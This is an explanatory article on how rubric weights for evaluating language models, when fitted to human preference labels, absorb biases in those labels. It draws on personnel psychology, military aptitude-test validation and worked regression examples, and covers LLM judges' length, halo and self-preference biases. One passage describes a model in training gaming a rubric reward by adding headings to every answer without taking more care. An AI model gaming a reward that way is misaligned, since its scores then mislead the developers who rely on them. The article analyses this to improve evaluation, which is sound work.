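# Criterion contamination in rubric weights fitted to human preference labels

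## Rubric weights and the preference labels they are fitted to

In the evaluation of language models, a rubric is a list of things to check in an answer, with a rule for adding the results into one score. Developers use rubrics for tasks that have no answer key, such as writing customer-service replies or giving medical advice, where an answer can be better or worse in several ways at once. They use the score to rank models, to pick the best of several candidate answers, or as the reward in training.

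Each thing the rubric checks is an item. One item might ask whether the facts are right, another whether the reply stays under a word limit. People can score the items, but at scale the scorer is usually an LLM judge, a second language model that receives the question, the answer and the text of the item and returns a verdict. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give a common formal version. The judge returns x = 1 if the answer satisfies the item and x = 0 if it does not. Every item has a weight w of zero or more, the weights sum to one, and the total for a rubric of K items is

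S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_K·x_K

Other rubrics put graded scores, such as 0 to 10, into the same sum.

The weights matter whenever two answers have different strengths. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the capital of France. One answer correctly names Paris; the other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing line. If the rubric has only those three items, weighted equally, the correct answer scores 1/3 and the wrong one scores 2/3. The correct answer scores higher only if correctness carries more than half of the total weight.

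### Where the weights come from

Experts can choose rubric weights directly. The rubric designers for *PanCanBench* (2026), a pancreatic cancer benchmark, assign each item up to 10 points according to its clinical and informational importance. Other clinicians can read these judgments and dispute them. A language model can also judge importance in place of an expert. Yang and colleagues had one decide which item in every pair mattered more, then computed weights from its decisions. On six sets of answer pairs with known preferences, scoring with these weights identified the preferred answer 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than scoring with equal weights.

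Equal weights are the common default. They need no data and so have no estimation error, but Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that equal weights do not give items equal influence. Suppose a judge gives valid computer code an average score of 9 and invalid code 3, but gives warm replies 7 and cold ones 5. Under equal weights, the code item moves the total three times as far as the warmth item, because an item's real influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between its two averages. With one small judge model, Fan and colleagues measured an average gap of about 22 units on the judge's raw scale, with a standard deviation of roughly 9 between items. Unequal gaps also distort weights set by an expert, so an item assigned 10 points may have more or less influence than the expert intended.

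The third source is a statistical fit to preference labels, records of which of two answers a human rater preferred. A procedure sets how much accuracy counts against tone by searching for the weights that make the rubric total agree best with the raters' choices. Psychologists have long faced the same choice between fitted and unfitted weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes called linear models "proper" if their weights optimally predict some outcome, such as a student's grades, and "improper" otherwise. Equal weights and expert weights are both improper by this definition.

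### The standard fit, step by step

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, set out a plain version of the procedure.

1. Raters compare two answers, A and B, to the same question and record which one they prefer.
2. An LLM judge scores both answers on every item. Go and colleagues then rescale each item's scores to mean 0 and variance 1, so that one unit represents the same amount of spread on every item.
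3. The analyst subtracts B's scores from A's, item by item. An item on which the two answers score alike drops out of that comparison.
4. Each difference gets multiplied by its item's weight, and the products add up to a single number, D. The probability that raters prefer A is then 1 / (1 + e^(−D)), the logistic function. At D = 0 it is one half.
5. The computer picks the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

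Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and detail a weight of 0.3. Answer A is one unit more accurate, and answer B is two units more detailed. Then D = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the predicted chance that raters choose A is 55%. The pair adds −log 0.55, about 0.60, to the total penalty if they chose A, and about 0.80 if they chose B. Fitting adjusts the two weights to minimize the total penalty over all pairs.

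The formula in the fourth step is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every answer has one underlying score and that only the difference between two scores affects the choice. Adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves the model's predictions unchanged. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cautions that real preferences may not have this structure. For instance, no set of scores can represent raters who mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The rubric version also assumes that the score is a weighted sum of the items.

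The ordinary reward model uses the same formula. It is a language model that learns from preference labels to score whole answers, and its scores are then used to train another model. It can pick up any regularity in the text that happens to predict the labels. Go and colleagues proposed the rubric version partly as a remedy, since a fit over named items can pick up far fewer spurious patterns. When they fitted their 14 coefficients on two separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, the two versions gave closer scores than two reward models did.

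The coefficients can also be inspected. On a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, the three largest were helpfulness (0.246), sufficient detail (0.235) and factuality (0.187). With a smaller judge, a different item had the largest coefficient, but sufficient detail was still weighted slightly more than factuality. The judge scored 13 of the 14 predictors. The other was answer length, which Go and colleagues added because it helped on their second dataset.

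### EcomWriteBench

A much larger example is *EcomWriteBench* (Liang, Cui et al., 2026), a commercial writing benchmark from the Chinese retailer JD.com. It has 3,861 requests from 69 tasks, including product descriptions, delivery messages and replies to customers. Its rubric draws on a shared pool of 37 items, called abilities, and each task uses only those that apply, about 15 on average. The items fall into six families: structure and format, fidelity to the input, conditional logic, content and intent, style and language, and safety and compliance. Three LLM judges each score an answer on one item at a time, in whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the rubric uses the average of their scores. Simple programs handle some of the mechanical checks.

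People who work in retail provided the preference labels. Liang and colleagues kept only the 18,780 pairs on which every rater favoured the same answer. They divided each item's score difference by its standard deviation and replaced the logistic function with a squared margin loss. Let D again be the weighted difference, now calculated as the preferred answer minus the other. The loss is 0 if D is 1 or more, and (1 − D)² otherwise. It is therefore 0.36 when the preferred answer leads by 0.4, and 2.25 when it trails by 0.5. This is close to the logistic fit, except that pairs stop affecting the weights once the preferred answer leads by 1 or more.

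Weights cannot be negative, so no item can count against an answer. If raters tended to prefer answers that did worse on an item, the fit can only set that item's weight to zero. The fit produces one set of global weights from all pairs, then a set for each of 13 categories, then a set for each task. An adjustable penalty can keep each set of weights close to the set one level above. The penalty makes little difference when labels are plentiful, and the best setting had no pull towards the global weights and a slight pull towards the category weights. It matters much more when labels are scarce. With about 11 pairs per task, weights fitted to each task alone agreed with the raters 78% of the time, compared with 84% when the penalty was used.

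Held-out agreement is the share of labelled pairs not used in fitting for which the rubric total is higher for the answer the raters preferred. Liang and colleagues split the requests within each task into five parts, fitted the weights on four and tested them on the fifth, in rotation. For comparison, the same three judges gave each answer a single overall score. Liang and colleagues then repeated the test on 39,321 pairs chosen by a looser rule, which required only a majority of the available ratings, with weights still fitted to unanimous pairs.

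| How the answers get their scores | Agreement, unanimous pairs | Agreement, majority pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One holistic score per judge | 78.5% | 69.2% |
| Items with equal weights | 82.5% | 72.7% |
| Items with global fitted weights | 85.2% | 75.1% |
| Items with category fitted weights | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Items with task fitted weights | 89.0% | 77.3% |

Splitting the judgment into items added four points on the unanimous pairs, and fitting the weights to each task added another six and a half. The methods rank in the same order in both columns, but their scores differ. The rubric's 89% applies only to the unanimous pairs, which are the easy ones.

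Two details of the test probably make the fitted weights look slightly better than they are. Liang and colleagues used the held-out parts both to choose the penalties and to report the result, though agreement stayed near 87% even with the worst penalty between category and task that they tried. They also counted ties as errors, and whole-number scores tie more often than finely weighted totals, so some of the gain may come from breaking ties. Neither detail seems large enough to explain the whole gap.

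Part of the gain also carries over to tasks whose labels were not used in the fit, where global weights beat equal weights 84.6% to 82.6%. The rest of the gain on a task depends on having labels for that same task.

Fitting the weights does not always help as much. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *SurveyLens*, fitted non-negative Bradley–Terry weights to a rubric for machine-written literature surveys, using a language model's preferences in place of human ones. On pairs of survey outlines, equal weights agreed with the judgments of seven computer scientists 80.2% of the time, and fitted weights 81.0%. The outline part of the rubric has only three broad aspects, so reweighting them may have little effect.

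Liang and colleagues also report each family's share of the total weight within a category. Structure and format had the largest share in food-delivery recommendations (42%) and personalised product feeds (40%). Content and intent led in customer service (42%) and product descriptions (41%). Style and language led in reminders to buy again (56%) and user reviews (63%). The style result is the most striking because that family has only three items. On a task with the average number of items, equal weights would give it at most about a fifth of the total.

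These shares vary in reliability. When Liang and colleagues refitted the weights on resampled requests, structure had the largest share in food delivery in 98% of the refits. In user reviews, a category with a single task, style had the largest share in only 51%.

Liang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the tasks. Product feeds appear in fixed display formats, so a formatting error does real damage. In a user review, the input largely determines the content, so answers differ mainly in how naturally they read. This explanation is plausible, but the weights alone cannot confirm it, because raters who simply liked smooth prose would also produce a high style weight. A low weight is just as hard to interpret. Almost every model scored near 10 on protecting personal data, so there were few differences from which to estimate how much raters value that item.

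### Two meanings of "criterion"

Much of the literature on rubrics calls each item a criterion, which Yang and colleagues define as a statement describing a property of an ideal answer. In psychology, a criterion has nearly the opposite role, as the outcome that a set of scores should predict. For example, an employer might check a hiring test against later performance on the job. SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, defines a criterion in *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024) as a standard, or an external measurement against which to evaluate something, and lists absenteeism, turnover and job performance among the common ones.

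From here on, "criterion" has the psychologists' meaning. Here, the criterion is the set of human preference labels that developers fit the weights to and test the total against. The things a rubric checks are items, whatever a given author calls them (abilities, aspects, features, attributes). Developers often test weights from other sources against preferences too. Yang and colleagues set their weights without labels but judged the result by its agreement with preferences.

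The criterion also differs from the target quality, which is what the rubric's owner wants to measure. For example, a retailer may want accurate and useful replies but have only a record of which reply a rater picked. Personnel psychologists call a criterion contaminated when it includes something outside the target, and deficient when it omits part of the target.

Preference datasets can differ sharply even on a single property. *JudgeProfile* (2026), which fits weights to 87 attributes of answers, found that verbosity is associated with the preferred answer in the Nectar dataset and with the rejected answer in PPE Best-of-K. A developer who fitted the same rubric to each dataset would reach opposite conclusions about long answers, and the fitting procedure would not show which conclusion, if either, matched the target quality.

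## Contaminated and deficient criteria in personnel psychology

The gap between a criterion and its target is an old problem in personnel psychology. Early in the twentieth century, employers with high accident rates and heavy staff turnover began to look for tests that would predict which applicants would do well. A psychologist would give people several tests, collect a record of their performance at work, and weight the tests so that their total best predicted that record. The tests were the predictors and the record was the criterion. The correlation between the two, called the test's validity, is 0 if there is no linear relationship and 1 if the prediction is perfect. A value of 0.4 is not unusual.

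Psychologists put much more care into the tests than into the records of job performance used to validate them. Employers supplied whatever they had, usually attendance figures, supervisors' ratings or training grades, which the National Academies later called "measures of convenience". Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias*, complained that their colleagues insisted on validating every test but gave little attention to constructing criteria. The criterion limits what the weights can achieve. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, points out that a set of tests can predict its criterion very well and still do the employer little good if the criterion is inappropriate.

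### The ultimate criterion and four kinds of bias

In 1949 Robert Thorndike used the term "ultimate criterion" for what an employer wants to predict. His definition, which appears in the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), is "the complete final goal of a particular type of selection or training". For a mechanic, that might mean years of sound and safe repairs, including difficult ones that nobody planned for. No employer can record all of this, so every usable criterion is an approximation, and the value of a validation study depends on how close the approximation is.

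Brogden and Taylor sorted the ways in which a criterion can go wrong into four kinds of bias, which SIOP still teaches:

- Deficiency occurs, for example, when a mechanics' course grades only written work and leaves out the handling of equipment.
- Contamination occurs, for example, when a salesperson's figures depend partly on the territory, which the salesperson did not choose.
- Scale unit bias means that equal differences in score stand for unequal differences in performance. On a supervisor's five-point scale, a small improvement might take a worker from 3 to 4, while only a very large one earns a 5.
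- Distortion is the use of wrong weights when the employer combines parts of the criterion. A call centre that counts speed heavily and solved problems lightly has the right parts in the wrong proportions.

### When a faulty criterion changes the weights

The National Research Council, drawing on Brogden and Taylor, reports that contamination is most serious when the irrelevant factor correlates with the predictors. Suppose supervisors give higher ratings to workers who speak well, in a job where speaking matters little. If the employer uses a vocabulary test, it will predict the ratings and gain weight, because regression gives weight to a test for predicting any part of the criterion, relevant or not. If the employer instead uses only tests unrelated to speech, the supervisors' preference just adds noise to the ratings.

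Deficiency is also most serious when the missing element is related to the predictors. If the ratings leave out the quality of repairs, a test of mechanical knowledge will get too little weight. If no test is related to repairs, the omission doesn't change the weights, but the employer still learns nothing about who repairs machines well.

Both faults can occur together. Lee Cronbach warned in 1971 that a faulty criterion can make one predictor look more valid than it is and another less valid. In the example, the vocabulary test would look more valid than it is, and the mechanical test less. The employer would hire better talkers but worse mechanics, even though the total score might still correlate well with the ratings.

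Gottfredson contrasts this with a criterion that is only unreliable, meaning it contains a lot of random error. Suppose a perfectly reliable criterion would give the mechanical test a standardized weight of 0.50 and the vocabulary test 0.25. If only 64% of the variation in the criterion reflects real differences between workers, both weights are multiplied by the square root of 0.64, which reduces them to 0.40 and 0.20. The mechanical test still counts twice as much, so the employer ranks applicants in the same order. A contaminated criterion might instead produce weights of 0.30 and 0.40. An applicant who is strong only in vocabulary would then rank above one who is strong only in mechanics.

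The contrast holds only in a large enough sample, because in a small one random error also makes the estimated weights erratic. Gottfredson adds that bias in the criterion does not affect the choice of tests if it is uncorrelated with the predictors. But an employer usually cannot tell whether a criterion has substantial biases, or whether they correlate with the tests.

In one well-known case, the predictor itself contaminates the criterion. SIOP describes a supervisor who learns that a worker got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates that worker's decisions. The score may affect the rating at least as much as the worker's real ability does. The test will then seem to predict good decisions even if the reasoning it measures is useless in the job. An employer can prevent this by keeping test scores from the people who rate performance.

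### The military's search for a better criterion

The US military made what may be the most thorough attempt to replace a convenient criterion with a better one. It selects recruits and assigns them to jobs with the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), which then consisted of ten paper-and-pencil tests of verbal, quantitative and technical ability and perceptual speed. Each service combined the tests into composites for different families of jobs. The military justified the tests mainly by showing that they predicted grades in training courses.

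Then a scoring error undermined confidence in the system. Versions of the ASVAB introduced in 1976 gave inflated scores. Maier and Hiatt (1984) report in *An Evaluation of Using Job Performance Tests to Validate ASVAB Qualification Standards* that about a quarter of the recruits who entered before the military replaced those versions in 1980 should not have qualified. Congress wanted to know whether these people did their jobs badly. Researchers knew that the ASVAB predicted training grades, but little about how it related to work after training.

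The Job Performance Measurement Project was meant to fill the gap. Its main criterion was a hands-on test, in which people did real tasks from their own job while a trained observer marked each step pass or fail. A typical test had about 15 tasks and took four to eight hours. Navy machinist's mates took theirs in a ship's engine room, where one task was to respond to a loss of oil pressure in the main engine. The services developed such tests for 28 occupations. According to the National Research Council, the project had cost almost $28 million by September 1989.

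The ASVAB did predict hands-on performance. Across 23 jobs, the median correlation for a general composite, the Armed Forces Qualification Test, was 0.26. Only people who had already qualified for a job could take its hands-on test, which narrows the range of scores and lowers the correlation. Correcting for this raised the median to 0.38. Composites designed for particular job families did better, with a corrected median of 0.50 across the 13 Army and Marine Corps jobs with reported results.

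The ASVAB's apparent validity depended heavily on the criterion. Maier and Hiatt compared three criteria in a Marine Corps pilot study. The table gives the corrected correlation of each criterion with the relevant aptitude composite.

| Job (length of training) | Hands-on test | Written job test | Training grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground radio repair (37 weeks) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Automotive mechanic (13 weeks) | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
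| Infantry rifleman (5 weeks) | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

The ASVAB predicted scores on the hands-on tests about equally well for all three jobs, but someone with only the training grades would have concluded that it was excellent for choosing mechanics and poor for choosing riflemen.

The written job tests gave higher figures than the hands-on tests in every row, and the larger project found the same in all 13 jobs for which it had both measures. The National Research Council attributes this to contamination shared by predictor and criterion. The ASVAB and the job knowledge tests were both multiple-choice tests on paper, so people good at such tests would tend to do well on both. Random error could also produce a gap, because a less reliable criterion lowers every correlation. It probably explains part of the difference for mechanics, whose hands-on test had lower internal consistency (how well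 the parts of a test agree) than the written one. For radio repair, the two tests had nearly equal internal consistency (0.81 and 0.83), yet the composite still predicted the written test much better.

The order of the predictors also changed, which matters more for the weights than a uniform rise in validity would. For riflemen, verbal, quantitative and technical ability predicted scores on a written test about equally well, with verbal ability slightly ahead and technical ability slightly behind. On the hands-on test, technical ability was the best predictor. This is the pattern Cronbach described. An analyst who fitted weights to the written test would have overweighted verbal ability for predicting hands-on performance.

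A shared contaminant can also hide differences between jobs. Years of studies that used training grades as the criterion had found only modest differences between jobs in which ASVAB tests predicted success. With hands-on criteria, the Auto/Shop test was the best predictor for one group of Army mechanics (0.26), while the two mathematics tests were the best predictors for administrative specialists (0.31 and 0.30). The National Research Council chose these jobs to illustrate a contrast, and many other jobs had more similar patterns.

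### Ratings, and the limits of the hands-on test

Supervisors' ratings are the most common criterion in industry, but they correlated weakly with hands-on performance in nine Army jobs: 0.18 to 0.28 for job-specific ratings, compared with 0.35 to 0.57 for written job knowledge tests. The National Research Council notes that raters tend to develop one overall impression of a person, however detailed the rating form, and that personal liking affects this impression.

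The ratings may have been right despite the low correlations. The Army also grouped its performance measures into five broad factors. For the two technical factors, which included the hands-on tests, measures of personality and interests added little to the ASVAB's predictions. For effort and leadership, personal discipline, and fitness and bearing, which came mainly from ratings and administrative records, measures of personality and interests improved the predictions and were sometimes the best predictors. An employer who used ratings would therefore give a personality test much more weight than one who used hands-on tests. We can't tell from the correlations alone whether this is because the ratings capture effort and discipline, which the hands-on tests were never designed to measure, or because supervisors like certain personalities.

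The hands-on test also fell short of the ultimate criterion. Its designers deliberately measured what people can do and left out what they will do from day to day. The total score also depended on how the services weighted the tasks. For Marine riflemen, general technical aptitude correlated 0.51 with land navigation but only 0.13 with live rifle fire, so giving navigation more weight relative to shooting would have made the ASVAB look more valid. The Marine Corps took its weights from expert judgments of importance, and the National Research Council does not dispute them, but poor judgments would have produced distortion in Brogden and Taylor's sense.

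The scores were also somewhat contaminated. In the pilot study, the mechanics tested by one administrator averaged 75.1 at first, then 71.8 after the administrators were told to give fewer hints. Scores also differed between administrators, but these differences were unrelated to the aptitude scores of the people tested, so by the rule above they should do little harm to the weights. Maier and Hiatt removed them anyway by rescaling each administrator's scores to the same mean and spread.

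The choice of criterion also affected comparisons between groups. Black service members scored on average 0.85 standard deviations below nonminority members on the general ASVAB composite and 0.78 below on the written job tests, but only 0.36 below on the hands-on tests. The National Research Council suspects that the paper format had a strong effect. Gottfredson cautions against simply adopting the measure with the smallest gap, since it may leave out a skill the job requires. The employer has to establish what each measure covers before deciding which is biased.

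Maier and Hiatt provide a good argument against this expense. They used hands-on and written tests together to work out new minimum scores for the three Marine jobs, and arrived at 115, 95 and 85. The existing standards, based on training grades, were 115, 90 and 80. They concluded that, for technical jobs, training grades were about as satisfactory as the costly job tests. This is reassuring about the minimum scores, although those also depended on assumptions about how many people could do each job and how many failures the Marine Corps would accept. The result offers less reassurance about weights, because Maier and Hiatt set new cut-offs on existing composites and did not refit the composites. The military has continued to use both kinds of evidence, and according to DTAC's *Appropriate Use of ASVAB Scores* (2026), studies have now validated the ASVAB against job performance in a broad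 range of occupations as well as against training grades.

### From job tests to rubrics

The parts of a fitted rubric correspond closely to the parts of a selection study.

| Personnel selection | Fitted rubric |
|---|---|
| Aptitude tests (predictors) | Items |
| Weights that best predict the performance measure | Fitted weights |
| Training grades, ratings or hands-on scores (criterion) | Preference labels |
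| Ultimate criterion | Target quality |
| Correlation with the performance measure | Held-out agreement |

All four biases have counterparts in preference labels, once someone has decided what the target quality is. Labels are deficient if raters do not check facts, and contaminated if raters favour long answers for their length alone. They have unequal units because narrow and overwhelming preferences are recorded the same way. They are distorted if tone and accuracy both belong in the target but raters give tone too much weight.

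Gottfredson's contrast also applies to rubric weights fitted to preference labels. Raters who sometimes choose carelessly should mostly shrink the weights by similar proportions, which leaves the ranking of answers nearly unchanged. Raters who consistently reward a quality that a rubric item also picks up will change the weights relative to one another. Collecting more labels from the same raters helps with carelessness but not with a consistent preference.

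Shared contamination is probably a greater danger for rubrics than it was for the military. Recruits took the ASVAB months or years before anyone measured their work, and the hands-on test had a completely different format. An LLM judge and a human rater, however, read the same answer. If polished wording leads the judge to give a higher accuracy score and the rater to prefer the answer, the accuracy item will look valid because the wording influenced both. A rater who sees the rubric's scores before choosing is also in the same position as the supervisor who has seen the test score.

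The analogy is weaker once the weights have been fitted. An employer who only wants to predict performance need not care why a vocabulary test works. But a rubric's owner often uses the total as the measure of quality itself, which makes the rubric more like a performance measure than a selection test. Gottfredson warns that performance measures can lose their validity once pay or promotion depends on them, because workers and supervisors then have a reason to game them. She cites Bartlett's (1983) finding that scores on the same measure are sometimes uncorrelated when one set is collected for research and the other for appraisal.

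This pressure is much stronger when the rubric supplies the reward in training. A selection test ranks people whose abilities are already largely fixed, whereas training changes the answers so that they score higher. If headings have a small undeserved weight because careful writers in the preference data happened to use them, the error may do little harm in a ranking of existing answers, where headings still correlate with care. But a model in training can add headings to every answer without taking any more care, and the correlation that gave headings their weight then disappears.

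## How a bias in the labels enters the weights

Regression can recover the weights behind a set of scores if the scores were calculated from the items. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) did this in *Autorubric* with 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry exam questions. Teaching assistants had marked each answer true or false on six to eight items and given it a score, but the data did not include how many points each item was worth. Rao and Callison-Burch subtracted any manual adjustments from the scores and regressed the result on the item marks.

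On three of the questions, the weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in scores and came out close to whole numbers, as expected from a marking scheme. For a question on ionization energies, a full explanation of one relationship was worth 1.97 points and a partial one 0.99. The other six items were worth between 0.95 and 1.03.

On the remaining question, R² was only 0.54. Rao and Callison-Burch point to manual adjustments on 17% of the answers, and to 13 answers that the assistants had given full marks as a whole without ticking any item. Yet the weights for this question were all 1.00 or 2.00, even closer to whole numbers than those for the other questions. The 13 answers could worsen the fit but not move the weights, because the regression had no constant term and so predicted a score of zero for any answer with no items ticked, whatever the weights were. By a rough calculation,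 these answers are enough on their own to lower R² to about a half.

So an influence from outside the rubric can be large and still leave the weights alone.

### The bias formula

Suppose a rubric has two items, accuracy and thoroughness, and raters also like longer answers, although the rubric's owner does not care about length. Length is then a nuisance feature, a property that moves the labels without being part of the target quality. For a pair of answers, let x₁ and x₂ be the differences in accuracy and thoroughness, and let z be the difference in length. The strength of the raters' preference is

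y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + g·z + e

where b₁ and b₂ are the weights raters give to the two items, g is the weight they give to length, and e is random error.

The difference in length has a part that the items predict and a remainder, u, that is uncorrelated with them:

z = d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + u

Substituting this into the first equation gives

y = (b₁ + g·d₁)x₁ + (b₂ + g·d₂)x₂ + (g·u + e)

An analyst who fits weights to the items alone will therefore get b + g·d for each item instead of b. Statisticians call the extra term, g·d, omitted-variable bias. Here g is the raters' weight on length, and d is how much longer an answer tends to be when it scores one unit higher on that item and the same on the others. The remainder u only adds to the random error.

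The value of g depends on the raters, and d depends on the answers they compared, so the same raters could produce quite different weights from a different set of answers. If d is zero for every item, the bias disappears. This is the National Research Council's rule about contamination in algebraic form.

Deficiency biases the weights in the same way, but in the opposite direction. If raters never check whether the sources an answer cites exist, a rubric item that correlates with real sources gets too little weight.

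### A worked example

Suppose every difference has a standard deviation of 1. The owner wants weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for thoroughness. The raters use the same weights but also give length a weight of 0.4. Accuracy and thoroughness correlate 0.2. Length correlates 0 with accuracy and 0.6 with thoroughness.

The coefficients d₁ and d₂ have to reproduce those two correlations with length:

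d₁ + 0.2·d₂ = 0

0.2·d₁ + d₂ = 0.6

The solution is d₁ = −0.125 and d₂ = 0.625. Multiplying by 0.4 gives biases of −0.05 and 0.25, so the fit returns 0.65 for accuracy and 0.55 for thoroughness.

Accuracy loses a little weight even though it is uncorrelated with length. Among equally thorough answers in these data, the more accurate ones are slightly shorter, so the raters' preference for length counts against them. The loss grows as accuracy and thoroughness become more strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.6, the fitted weights would be 0.475 for accuracy and 0.675 for thoroughness, so thoroughness would count for more than accuracy.

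Raters may also miss errors, since checking facts takes time. If they notice only half of each difference in accuracy, b₁ falls from 0.7 to 0.35 and the fit returns 0.30 and 0.55.

Now take two answers. A is one unit more accurate, and B is 1.4 units more thorough.

| What the raters respond to | Accuracy weight | Thoroughness weight | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target quality only | 0.70 | 0.30 | +0.28 |
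| Target quality and length | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.12 |
| The same, with half of accuracy unnoticed | 0.30 | 0.55 | −0.47 |

The owner would choose A, but both sets of faulty weights give B the higher score. For B to win, its lead in thoroughness must exceed 2.3 times A's lead in accuracy under the owner's weights, but only 1.2 times under the weights in the second row.

The rubric makes this mistake even when B isn't longer than A. In these data, an answer that differs from another as B does from A is on average one unit longer. Raters add 0.4 for each unit of length, which turns a lead of 0.28 for A into a lead of 0.12 for B. The fitted weights apply this average length effect to every pair. But if B says more in the same number of words, the raters would pick A, so the rubric chooses an answer that neither its owner nor its raters prefer.

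### Choices instead of ratings

Raters usually record only which answer they prefer, so analysts use a logistic fit. Yoneoka, Henmi and colleagues (2015), in *Synthesis of clinical prediction models under different sets of covariates*, derive the corresponding formula for medical risk models that leave out a relevant variable. If the missing variable is normally distributed given the others, each logistic weight is approximately b + g·d, as before, divided by

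√(1 + 0.35·g²·v)

where v is the variance of u. The divisor is the same for every item, so it does not change the ranking of answers. It is also often small. With the weights of the worked example it is 1.02, and it would reach 1.37 if raters gave length a weight of 2.

The divisor does matter when someone compares two fits with different items. Karlson, Popham and Holm (2021), in *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits*, call this rescaling bias. *Making apples from oranges* gives an extreme example in which a randomly assigned treatment multiplies the odds of an outcome by 10 at every level of another variable. If the analyst leaves that variable out, the odds ratio drops to about 1.6, although the variable is unrelated to who gets the treatment. A larger sample does not prevent this. A rubric developer who adds an item and sees all the other weights grow may therefore have learned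 nothing about those items. The ratios between weights are safer to compare.

The squared margin loss that Liang and colleagues used for EcomWriteBench has no equally simple formula. The bias should arise there too, because the fit can account for the raters' choices only through the rubric items.

Assuming that raters add up separate scores is a bigger simplification. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) covers 75,859 reviews for ICLR, a machine learning conference where reviewers score several aspects of a paper and then give an overall rating. A weighted sum of the aspect scores predicted unseen overall ratings worse than any of the more flexible models tried, and the effect of a higher score on one aspect depended substantially on the other scores. Preference raters may well be similar. For instance, they may give little credit for thoroughness when an answer is wrong. If so, the fitted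 weights are averages over the answers in the data, and b + g·d is only an approximation.

### An item that names the nuisance feature

A nuisance feature can reach the rubric total in four ways, the simplest being as an item in the rubric. If length is an item, d is 1 for that item and 0 for the rest. The fit then gives the other two items weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and length a weight of 0.4. Go and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, with answer length as one of its 14 predictors. The owner can at least see the weight on length and decide whether it is justified. However, deleting the item and refitting would move the bias back into the weight on thoroughness.

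Most rubrics are less direct. EcomWriteBench's length and emoji items measure whether the answer follows the limits and rules in the request, not how long it is or how many emoji it has. The weights can still mix two motives. If most requests set a maximum length, raters who care about the limit and raters who just like short answers will both raise the weight of the length item.

### An item that correlates with the nuisance feature

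In the worked example, the weight on thoroughness includes some of the effect of length on the preference labels, because thorough answers tend to be longer. This can happen even if every rubric score is correct.

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six configurations of two language models answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six then graded all the answers, mostly against official answers or marking criteria. Within a question, length and score correlated at 0.6 to 0.7, but when Lin compared the writers with one another, Lin found no sign that the judges rewarded length itself. The longer answers met more of the rubric's requirements.

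Lin's figure is for the total score on exam questions, so it is only a rough guide to a single item in a preference dataset, but it suggests that the 0.6 in the worked example is realistic. Even an entirely legitimate correlation can bring an illegitimate preference into the weights.

Some items in EcomWriteBench are likely candidates for this bias. One rewards specific and informative content over generic filler, and another rewards warmth and attentiveness in replies to customers. Both qualities usually take more words, so both items would gain undeserved weight if the retail workers who labelled the pairs liked length for its own sake.

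### An LLM judge that shares the raters' bias

The item scores may also contain the nuisance feature. Suppose an LLM judge adds half a unit to an answer's accuracy score for every extra unit of length, and the raters are as in the first version of the worked example. If we standardize the judge's scores and fit the weights, we get 0.79 for accuracy and 0.33 for thoroughness. These are 71% and 29% of the total, almost exactly the shares the owner asked for.

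But the total is still contaminated. If two answers are equally accurate and thorough but one is a unit longer, the longer one scores 0.36 higher because the judge overrates its accuracy. This is nearly the full 0.4 that the raters give to length. An owner who inspected the weights would see nothing wrong, because the error is in the accuracy score.

It is less clear how often judges behave like this. Lin's judges did not favour long answers, but on most questions they had an official answer for comparison. When Lin removed both the official answers and the marking criteria from a set of 12 questions, agreement between judges fell from 0.888 to 0.628, where 1 is perfect, and scores rose by 7% of full marks. Rubrics for open-ended tasks seldom come with an official answer, so Lin's main experiment is only weak evidence that judges using them would show no length bias.

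Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 judges on 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. The judges' harshness differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Constant harshness does not distort fitted weights, because it cancels when the analyst subtracts one answer's score from the other's. Halo, where one overall impression affects the scores for separate qualities, as already seen in supervisors' ratings, does not cancel this way. If polished wording creates that impression, it will affect the scores on every item, not just accuracy, and the items will correlate more with each other.

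Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the judges had more halo than trained human raters. Scoring each quality in a separate call roughly halved the judges' halo. Averaging repeated calls to the same judge made the scores more stable but not more accurate.

When fitting their weights, Liang and colleagues had the judges score one item at a time and told them to ignore the answer's overall quality. To score models for the final benchmark, they grouped all the items of a family into one call, which took about 60% fewer calls. They report that the grouped scores were closer to the separate scores than scores from a single call for all items were. Even so, they may be applying the weights to scores with somewhat more halo than the scores they used to fit the weights.

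A judge can also miss the nuisance feature when an item asks about it. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini-3-Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, using reference labels that were mostly generated by a language model. The judge identified 70% of the replies labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too verbose. With a judge like this, an item meant to catch padding would miss most of it.

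Judges may also favour their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) analysed about 212,000 item verdicts on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, and found that this bias was stronger on items that describe a fault and on some themes, including communication. It would affect the weights if human raters also liked the judge model's answers for reasons outside the target quality.

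Random errors by the judge also distort the weights, unlike random errors by the raters. Suppose the labels reflect the target quality perfectly, but half of the variance in the judge's accuracy scores is noise. The fit then returns about 0.48 for accuracy and 0.37 for thoroughness. Some of the weight that belongs to accuracy goes to thoroughness because the two correlate and the judge measures thoroughness better. A low weight on accuracy therefore does not prove that raters overlook facts.

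### Items chosen because they predict the labels

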